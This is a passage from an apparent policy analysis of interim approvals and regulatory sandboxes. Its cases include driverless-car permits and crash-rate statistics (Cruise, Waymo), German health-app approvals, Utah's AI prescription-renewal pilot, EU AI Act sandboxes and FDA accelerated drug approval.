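The 50,000-mile requirement is too short to screen out any but very unsafe systems. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets in four US urban areas. At that rate, they would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash is compatible with a crash rate up to 15 times the human one.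 A system that crashed five times as often as human drivers would still have a 36% chance of completing the distance without a crash.

The new reporting duties should help because they cover events far more common than crashes. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and cannot move, along with miles driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has separately required crash reports since 2021.

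Some of California's 2026 rules respond to problems that appeared only once driverless cars were on the road. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists cars that blocked emergency crews and drove into crime scenes. Police in San Bruno stopped one after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver. According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, officers can now send a notice to the manufacturer, which must tell the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if others were in danger. Emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and the companies have two minutes to direct the cars to leave.

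The DMV can suspend a permit, and it can now also restrict a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. The Public Utilities Commission can suspend its own permits. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements for robotaxis unchanged.

### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had gained its permissions in small steps. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars, on some San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, run paid services across the city at any hour. City officials objected. The fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars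 got in its way.

A week after the vote expanded Cruise's service, one of its cars collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. About a day later, a different agency, the DMV, began investigating and asked Cruise to halve its fleet to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and the company agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car began to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

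A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. According to the firm, staff tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

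On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so it was in effect back at the first permit stage.

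Cruise never regained the right to drive without a human in California. It stopped driverless service nationwide two days after losing that right, and later recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company then cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Losing permission to operate was a far larger penalty than the fines, which came to about $2 million.

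Revocation was also politically easy by the standards of the previous sections, because Cruise had not become entrenched. Its fleet was small, few people depended on it, and the city already wanted to restrain it.

### Did the interim data warn of the problem?

The data gave some warning that Cruise's cars crashed too often. They gave none that a car might drag somebody after a crash.

Teoh and colleagues later judged that 27 of the crashes Cruise reported in driverless operation were serious enough for an ordinary driver to call the police, and that another 14 may have been. Cruise said in autumn 2023 that its cars had driven more than 5 million miles without a driver. That gives roughly 5 such crashes per million miles, or 8 if the uncertain cases are included, compared with 2.7 for human drivers in San Francisco that year.

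*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco up to August 2023, using crash and mileage records that companies had filed with the state. Driverless Cruise cars crashed more often per mile than Uber drivers, and driverless Waymo cars crashed less often. The samples were too small for a firm conclusion. The state already had the records when the commission voted, or received them soon afterwards, and a regulator that had made the same comparison might have expanded Waymo's service first.

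Cruise had published a benchmark more favourable to itself, *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, which put human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco at 64.9 crashes per million miles, including minor ones, based on 5.6 million miles of driving. *Initial Indications* criticised this benchmark because its assumptions would make human drivers look worse than they were. For example, it was unclear how the researchers had decided which crashes fell inside the city. A company that chooses the benchmark during its own interim period can make an ambiguous record look good.

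The dragging was a much rarer kind of failure. In its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of one in the first million miles, the distance Cruise had compared with its benchmark, was between 1% and 10%, and the chance in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. The crash itself revealed the flaw, as a limited release is supposed to do, but the regulators could learn from it only once they had the whole video. Having several agencies helped, because Cruise had to deceive all of them for the omission to last.

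### What the crash record has established since

Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its full driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Almost everything known about crash rates is therefore about Waymo.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and intersection crashes with other vehicles in which an airbag deployed were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

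In a paper submitted to a journal, Teoh and colleagues compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. The researchers are from outside Waymo, but the company supplied its mileage data.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would probably report to police | 64 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
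| Causing injury | 14 | −81% | −89% to −68% |
| Waymo runs into the car ahead | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Another car runs into Waymo from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The last two rows are compatible with no difference at all, and the cyclist figure says almost nothing because it rests on three crashes.

The main difficulty is that companies must report scrapes that human drivers would not report. Three researchers read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, or 17%. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have been 80% higher than the human rate. The two rates would match if about 55% of Waymo's crashes were reportable, so the researchers' judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Police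 records allow a rough check on that judgement. Across all companies, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers counted 159 of the 736 as reportable.

But companies write the narratives. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model classify every operator's crash reports from the narratives alone, then compared the results with the coded data that companies file with them. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other party. The model's classification matched in 7 of them. When the coded data named a police agency, 46% of the narratives didn't mention the police and read like trivial incidents. Anyone who judges severity from the narratives may therefore undercount serious crashes.

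Jang also found that about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries per crash between automated and human-driven cars disappears when counting only automated cars with somebody inside. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which explains part of the injury result but not all of it. Waymo's airbag figures, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, show a reduction of similar size.

Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers, a benchmark adjusted for unreported crashes and for the neighbourhoods where the cars drive. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. Because 3 is a small number, the reduction in these crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance.

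These results support a strong claim about Waymo's cars on city streets in warm places. They do not cover snow, and they leave out motorways because the company had driven too few miles on them. The benchmark is the average of all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so the data cannot show that Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive driver. The data also pool many software versions, and a new version could be worse than the record suggests.

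### How many miles would a comparison of deaths need?

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles are not enough to settle the question. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 3/*A* miles without an event to show that its rate is below a benchmark of *A* per mile. A fleet no better than the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing this test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the same minimum distance for road tests of automated driving.

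NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles on US roads in 2025. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death. But this estimate counts deaths, and it includes country roads and motorways. *High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* uses a fairer measure, which is how often a vehicle is involved in a crash that kills anybody, inside or outside it. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

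Waymo passed that distance long ago, but not without a fatal crash. By the end of 2025 its cars had been involved in at least two, in San Francisco and in Tempe, Arizona. In both, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. A regulator cannot simply let a fleet that fails the test keep driving until its record looks better, because each extension gives a fleet no safer than human drivers another chance to pass. Suppose the rule was no fatal crash in 136 million miles, and the regulator then let a fleet with one crash continue to 215 million miles, the distance that a test allowing one crash would have required from the start. A fleet no safer than human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

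A simple count leads to a similar conclusion. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports are missing. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Neither probability is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths.

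The distance needed depends on how much safer the cars really are. The table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the 5% significance level.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 290 million |
| 50% | about 880 million |
| 20% | about 6.5 billion |

Waymo may soon be able to show a very large reduction in deaths, if there is one. A smaller company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers could not show a reduction within any realistic interim period. Regulators have to estimate its effect on deaths by looking at injuries and serious crashes, and that estimate could be wrong if a system avoids common collisions but handles a rare situation terribly, as Cruise's did.

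### Places with fewer steps

Unlike California, Texas at first required no state permit for driverless vehicles. A 2017 law let companies run them if they were insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic law, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. When California suspended Cruise's permits, Texas had none to suspend, and Cruise's cars left Austin because the company decided to stop everywhere. A law passed in 2025 now requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. The state relies mostly on the company's own statement that it meets the conditions, but it can suspend or restrict the authorisation afterwards.

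Early crash figures don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer where permits are granted step by step. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, which had step-by-step permits, and 3% above it in Austin, which did not. But the Austin figure rests on two crashes in about 550,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo's injury crashes were 84% below the benchmark in Austin and 87% below it in Atlanta, which also had no step-by-step permits. They were 90% below it in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, which both had them.

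These numbers do not establish whether permits work. Waymo uses essentially the same software in all these cities and tested it in California for years, so Texas may be benefiting from California's rules. Cruise and Waymo went through the same steps in the same city with very different results. Companies that would have failed those steps may never have applied, or may have gone elsewhere. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit. The DMV cancelled their registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where one killed a pedestrian in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. California may have avoided that death on its own roads, but one crash cannot show that a permit would have prevented the death.

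Trucks have followed a similar route. California barred heavy driverless vehicles until this year, while the industry advanced in Texas (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Aurora and Kodiak received the first Californian test permits in August (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued over the new truck rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Both states will soon have driverless trucks under different rules, which is closer to a useful experiment, though every company would still have to publish its mileage and the firms would still choose where to operate.

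Britain has tried to write a complete system in advance. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise each self-driving vehicle against the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and to license the companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge inside. The full scheme is due in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers said that small commercial pilots could begin in spring 2026 under separate passenger permits, which last at most five years and need the consent of local taxi or bus authorities, a veto San Francisco did not have. The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator, with a heavier penalty if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The British scheme is too new to have produced crash rates worth comparing.

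### Why a fleet is easier to control than a model

The DMV could limit Cruise to 50 cars by day because each car has a number plate and can be in only one place. It could also suspend driverless cars and leave those with safety drivers on the road. A software model has no equivalent unit to count, since one account may belong to a student or to a company that runs thousands of copies at once. When the Commerce Department tried to bar only foreigners from two Anthropic models, the company had to switch them off for everyone.

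Crashes are also hard to hide completely. They leave damaged cars, injured people and witnesses, and the police may arrive whether or not the company calls them. By contrast, someone who receives bad advice from a model, or loses money to a fraud it helped write, may never know a model was involved. Even with cars, IIHS needed three people to read hundreds of narratives for one crash rate, and it calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow. For most uses of a general-purpose model, nobody has measured the human error rate that would serve as a benchmark.

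A company can withdraw a hosted model as quickly as it can ground a fleet, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. In both cars and models, a software fault is present in every copy. Cruise had to recall all 950 of its cars for a fault that had injured one person. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after Austin's school district reported at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. None of those incidents was a crash, so they would not have appeared in crash statistics.

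## What have trial approvals for health software and regulatory sandboxes shown?

Since 2020, Germany has used interim approvals to find out whether health apps work, whereas permits for self-driving cars mainly test whether a product is safe. Patients use these apps, called DiGA in Germany, to manage conditions such as depression, back pain and tinnitus. Each app must already meet the legal requirements for a medical device, so the approval determines only whether public health insurance pays for it.

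### How Germany approves health apps

BfArM, the German agency for medicines and medical devices, has three months to assess an application. It checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and whether the maker has proved that the app improves patients' health or care. If only the proof of benefit is missing, BfArM can give a low-risk app interim approval. The maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. Apps in a higher risk class need the proof from the start.

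GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, counted 74 apps that had joined the list by the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they joined. The other 60 began with an interim approval:

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 34 |
| Removed without proof of benefit | 16 |
| Still under interim approval | 10 |

Of the 50 apps with a final result, 34 (68%) earned conversion, although about one in five of those had to accept a narrower range of uses. *DiGA-Report 2025* (Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, 2026), from the app makers' association, reports that the makers of all the fully approved apps submitted randomised controlled trials. If BfArM had demanded proof from everyone at the start, patients would have waited about 20 months longer for the 34 successful apps, and insurers would never have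 paid for the 16 others. This assumes that the makers would have run the same trials without income from insurers, which some probably could not have done.

Many applicants also withdraw or are rejected by BfArM before this stage. According to the German health ministry, more than 200 manufacturers had applied since May 2020, but only 56 apps were on the list in December 2024. The 68% success rate therefore covers only apps that had already passed a demanding check.

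The 12-month deadline has had little force. Only 4 of the 34 successful apps earned conversion within a year, and half of the 34 took 24 months or more. Removals have become more common, though, and in 2025 BfArM removed seven apps, the most in any year, while adding six.

Even the 24-month limit does not always hold. BfArM removed a migraine app called sinCephalea in October 2024, two years after listing it, because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker won an urgent court order that put the app back on the list. Insurers had to keep paying €690 per prescription until another court ruling led to its removal in January 2026. Courts can therefore keep an approval in force during a dispute, even when the rules say it lapses automatically.

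### What the free first-year price does

The maker of an app sets its price for the first 12 months and negotiates the price from the 13th month with the insurers. But negotiations cannot start until the interim period is over, so the insurers keep paying the maker's price and reclaim the difference later. If BfArM removes the app, the price from the 13th month usually falls to zero, but the maker keeps its first-year income whatever the trial shows.

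For the 40 apps with a negotiated price, the average fell from €552 to €227, or 59%. Suppose an app sells 1,000 prescriptions a month at these prices, and BfArM decides after two years:

| Decision | First-year income | Second-year income |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Maker keeps €6.6 million | Maker keeps €2.7 million and repays €3.9 million |
| Removal | Maker keeps €6.6 million | Maker repays all €6.6 million |

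A maker therefore has a reason to charge a high price in the first year whether or not it expects its app to work. Average prices fit this, at €500 for the 16 removed apps, €539 for those later converted and €564 for those with proof from the start. An insurer could not have told from the price which apps would fail.

Letting makers set their own first-year prices does not seem to have attracted many that expected to fail. Insurers paid about €7.5 million for the removed apps in their first years, an average of less than €0.5 million per app, and half of the total went to two apps. Most makers would gain little from that after paying for a trial. The larger cost came from apps that stayed on the list. In total, insurers paid €56 million more in apps' first years than they would have paid at negotiated prices.

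Early sales can still help pay for the confirmatory trial, as Xu and colleagues' model of drug approvals shows. For a maker that sells 1,000 prescriptions a month, moving to the negotiated price at once would cost €3.9 million in the first year, and some makers might then abandon their trials. But the subsidy depends on sales, so an app for a common condition gets far more than an app for a rare one, even if their trials cost the same.

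The repayment rule for the second year should stop makers from delaying their evidence. In the earlier simple model, a firm delays if its market share during the interim period is larger than its chance of success. A German app can reach the whole insured market at once, so without repayment, every maker with any doubt about its evidence would delay. Repayment removes the gain from delay because the maker eventually keeps only what its evidence justifies.

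The rule works like the bonds described earlier, except that the maker holds the money and can spend it. By the end of 2025, nine makers had filed for insolvency, and insurers risked losing more than €25 million that they could reclaim for removed apps. The maker of sinCephalea entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025 while its app was still on sale, which alone could cost insurers over €10 million. A deposit, or a lower price from the 13th month, would have protected insurers better. In 2025, several makers voluntarily cut their prices during the interim period, which limited what they would later owe.

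Makers also use the interim period to build demand. German law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public but allows it for these apps, and GKV-Spitzenverband found makers claiming "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their apps were still under interim approval. Some makers work with telemedicine platforms, where a patient fills in a short questionnaire and then sees a doctor by video who can certify the need for the app. Patients activated 695,000 apps in 2025, and 307,000 of those activations were for Oviva Direkt, an obesity app that had already been converted to permanent approval. BfArM has not yet had to remove an app of that size. None of the apps it has removed earned much more than €2 million in its first year.

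Caps on what insurers pay limit the price of widely used apps, but apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt. The maker of a popular AI app can therefore charge more for longer than competitors whose apps are subject to the caps.

GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish interim approvals and have negotiated prices apply from the first day. The AOK insurers want much the same, and AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* puts the average entry price in 2025 and early 2026 at €595. The device makers' association, BVMed, replied that the insurers' conclusion is one-sided and that opaque or very high requirements may be part of the problem. The two sides have opposite financial interests, but most of the insurers' complaints concern the price. A lower entry price would address those complaints without ending interim approvals. BfArM has also removed about a third of the apps it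 has finished judging, which suggests that it acts on the evidence.

Parliament has introduced discounts for high sales and payment by results, both from 2027. In the draft that Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung opposed, the sales discount was at least 2% above 3,000 uses a year and at least 30% above 100,000. In October 2026, lawmakers were also considering a price cut equal to the share of users who quit within 28 days. The makers objected that some patients quit because they reach their goal quickly or go into hospital, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026).

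The health ministry also plans to require app makers to send BfArM regular data on how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. Insurers and app makers both call this needless bureaucracy. The data would add evidence from ordinary use to the trial results, although patients who keep using an app and answer questions about it are probably the ones it suits best.

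### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah let an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renew prescriptions under a scheme in which doctors supervise it less as it builds up a record. The system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The pilot is a regulatory sandbox because the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

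The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. It refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

The pilot is due to last 12 months and has three phases. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes the first two. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check the AI's decisions only afterwards.

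Utah's first phase is a sensible design because the state can count the AI's mistakes before they reach a patient, whereas in Germany patients use the app while the maker is still finding out whether it works. But the first phase shows little about how patients and pharmacists will behave when no doctor is checking.

Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a July 2025 company study of urgent-care video appointments. The company's AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five cases and chose a compatible treatment in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Renewing a blood pressure drug is a different task, which requires less diagnosis but more knowledge of the patient's history.

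The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review.

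The pilot was still in its first phase, so the sample was probably no larger than 250 patients. If each patient made one request, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 95%. If the second phase went the same way, the AI would renew about 720 of 1,000 prescriptions, and physicians would later disagree with about 65 of those renewals.

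Whether 65 disagreements are too many depends on what they are about. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases between none and "minor-to-moderate", but an outside doctor might have rated it differently. Physicians' agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of whether it was right, since a busy physician may go along with a recommendation already on the screen.

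Even if the second phase ended without a serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Deliberate misuse is a separate danger. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state's office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and would stop the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

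The office has no solid evidence of benefit yet, because it postponed most measurements of benefit until it knew more about safety. Measuring safety first protects patients, but it may leave little time to measure benefits. If the first 250 patients take at least five months, 1,250 would take more than two years at the same pace, and the pilot is due to end after one year. The state can give approved companies up to three years, so it could extend the pilot. If it does not, it will have to decide without knowing how the system performs under light supervision.

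Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and some licensing officials said the programme had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The office replied that physicians still reviewed every recommendation and that the AI could not handle controlled drugs or change treatments, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reported. Physician review of every recommendation is a good answer for the first phase, but it ends when the second begins. The board could reasonably have asked for a say in the move to the second phase, since it normally judges whether someone is fit to prescribe.

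Another dispute is whether the AI should have to see a patient's records from an in-person doctor, which could reveal a new kidney problem or a drug that the patient forgot to mention. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available to the AI with what American doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. Doctors' information is often incomplete too. That is a fair benchmark for average performance, but every copy of the AI would share any blind spot, as with self-driving cars.

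### AI devices that change after clearance

The FDA ordinarily requires a new application when a company makes a significant change to a medical device. In December 2022, Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the tests each changed version must pass, and the risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its X-ray analysis software on images from new scanners. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still require one.

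The device has full clearance from the start, so this is not an interim approval. The agency does not examine the evidence before each change, but each change must pass a test whose pass mark the company and the agency agreed in advance. This resembles the earlier suggestion that regulators should look at measured behaviour rather than version numbers. The main weaknesses are that the company checks its own results and that a plan can cover only changes the company foresaw, so the approach suits a single-purpose program much better than a general-purpose model.

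In 2017 the FDA began a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, to test whether it could vet a software developer once and then review that developer's products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 without creating a permanent scheme, concluding that such a system would need a new law. One of the main arguments for sandboxes is that regulators learn about their own rules by running them, as the FDA did here.

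### Britain's financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms in 2016. A firm can test a new product, such as a payment app, on a limited number of customers. Firms that need a licence can receive a restricted one that covers only the test, and can later ask the regulator to lift the restrictions. For those firms, the sandbox works much like an interim approval. Around 50 countries have since set up sandboxes, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*.

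*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to evaluate whether a sandbox helps firms raise money. The British sandbox admitted firms in groups at different dates, which allowed a comparison of funding changes between firms that had entered and firms that had not. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

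Comparing changes in this way accounts for lasting differences between firms and for trends that affect them all, but it cannot fully account for how the regulator chose the firms. If officials tend to admit firms that are about to grow quickly, those firms would have raised more money anyway. Still, the result is plausible, because investors in a new kind of financial product worry about what they cannot see inside the firm and whether the regulator will allow the product, and a place in the sandbox reduces both worries.

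None of these results measures safety. A firm can raise money, survive and file patents while its customers lose their savings, so its longer survival benefits society only if its products are good.

Suppose that a sandbox raises the survival rate from 50 to 60 in every 100 firms and that, as in the earlier worked example, each safe firm is worth +100 to society per period and each unsafe one −400. If 30% of the extra survivors are unsafe, society gains 7 safe firms and 3 unsafe ones, a net loss of 500 per period. If the regulator's supervision cuts the unsafe share to 10%, the same increase in survival produces a net gain of 500. The funding results are compatible with either outcome.

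Funding can also make an unsafe product harder to withdraw, especially if investors treat admission to a sandbox as a sign of official approval and expect the regulator not to reverse it. A sandbox that attracts investment may therefore need stricter rules for ending a test.

A study of harm would have to compare losses, complaints or fraud among customers of sandbox firms and customers of similar firms outside. If 1 in 1,000 customers outside the sandbox suffered a serious loss, and the sandbox halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most sandbox tests are too small for that, so researchers would have to pool many firms or follow them for years after they leave. Regulatory learning should be easier to study, because officials could write down what they expect before each test, then record whether the result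 changed a rule or a decision about the firm.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for limited testing of AI systems in regulatory sandboxes. Article 57 requires every member state to set up at least one, alone or with other states, and Article 58 sets out how they should work. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, though the EU has since been revising the act's timetable. Spain began earlier and chose 12 high-risk systems for its first round in April 2025.

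In a sandbox under the EU's AI Act, a developer and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on sale. The authority can suspend the test if it finds serious risks that the developer cannot reduce. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. This is a smaller concession than Utah's promise not to enforce its conduct laws, because European liability rules still give the developer a reason to be careful.

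At the end, the developer receives a report on what it did and learned. It can use the report to speed up the ordinary checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale, but the report does not replace them, so leaving the sandbox does not count as conversion. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain public-interest projects, such as those in health or energy, under strict conditions.

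Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox for certain high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or judging who can have a loan. A developer must submit a plan to the authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise. The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by up to another six. Participants must generally give informed consent under Article 61 and can leave at any time. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

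That last condition applies the earlier argument about reversibility to individual people. If the job is still open, an employer can reconsider an applicant whom the AI wrongly rejected. So a developer would have to run the test alongside the existing process, or keep places open until someone had checked the AI's choices. The 30-day rule is riskier because an understaffed authority could let a badly designed test begin without reading the plan. De Mooy's proposal to let developers release frontier models when a review runs late has the same weakness.

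Consent also limits what officials can learn. Applicants who agree to let an AI judge them may be more confident or better qualified than those who refuse, so a test on volunteers could miss the people the system treats worst. A year may also be too short to show whether the AI picked good employees.

The act requires national authorities to report on the sandboxes each year to the European Commission's AI Office and the board of member states, and to cover incidents and lessons as well as good practice. If they count incidents in the same way and state how many people took part in each test, researchers could compare harm across countries, which the British funding data do not allow.

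## Have provisional approvals of medicines and pesticides improved outcomes?

Regulators have given interim approval to medicines for much longer than to health apps or self-driving cars. The US FDA granted 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021. The results are uneven. A few drugs reached patients years early and added tens of thousands of years of life. But in a study of about 179,000 older Americans with cancer, about half took a drug that did not help people live longer.

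### How accelerated approval works

In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA to demand antiviral drugs that companies were still testing, as Xu and colleagues recount. The agency responded in 1992 with an interim approval that it calls accelerated approval. A company ordinarily has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better, but for accelerated approval it can instead show an effect on a stand-in measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. For cancer drugs, this measure is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company can then sell the drug for that disease to anyone with a prescription while it runs a confirmatory trial.

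Provisional approval of a medicine does not cap the number of patients who can receive it, so the safeguard is the trial. The stand-in measure can also be misleading. A tumour may shrink for a few months and then grow back, while the drug's side effects shorten other patients' lives.

The FDA's accelerated approval programme worked well at first. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance*, which covers December 1992 to December 2021, found that 65% of approvals in the first ten years were for infectious diseases, mainly HIV, where blood tests turned out to predict survival well. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 44 of that decade's 52 approvals to full approval. In the last ten years of the period, 83% of approvals were for cancer, where the measures used in place of survival predict it less well.

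### How many of the drugs proved their benefit

A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined what happened to cancer drugs after accelerated approval, counting each approved use of a drug separately. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports the results for the 46 uses for which the drug's maker had had at least five years to finish a trial. The researchers counted a use as beneficial if the trial showed longer survival or better quality of life.

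| Outcome for the 46 uses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trial showed a benefit | 20 | 43% |
| FDA converted the approval | 29 | 63% |
| Approval withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Trial still running, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

The FDA therefore converted at least nine uses to full approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. It often accepted a second stand-in measure, such as the time before the cancer starts growing again. In one case it converted an approval after a negative trial. Cliff pointed out that conversion takes away much of the agency's leverage to get further trials finished or remove the drug.

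Critics of the study say its test was too strict. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* cites Gleevec, which turned a deadly form of leukaemia into a manageable disease. The FDA converted Gleevec's approval to full approval in 2003 because the drug delayed the disease's progress. No trial will ever measure how much longer patients live with Gleevec, since doctors would have to withhold an effective treatment from half the patients. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, a 2024 commentary by staff of the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed research group, adds that the study counted every drug equally, although some have many more patients than others.

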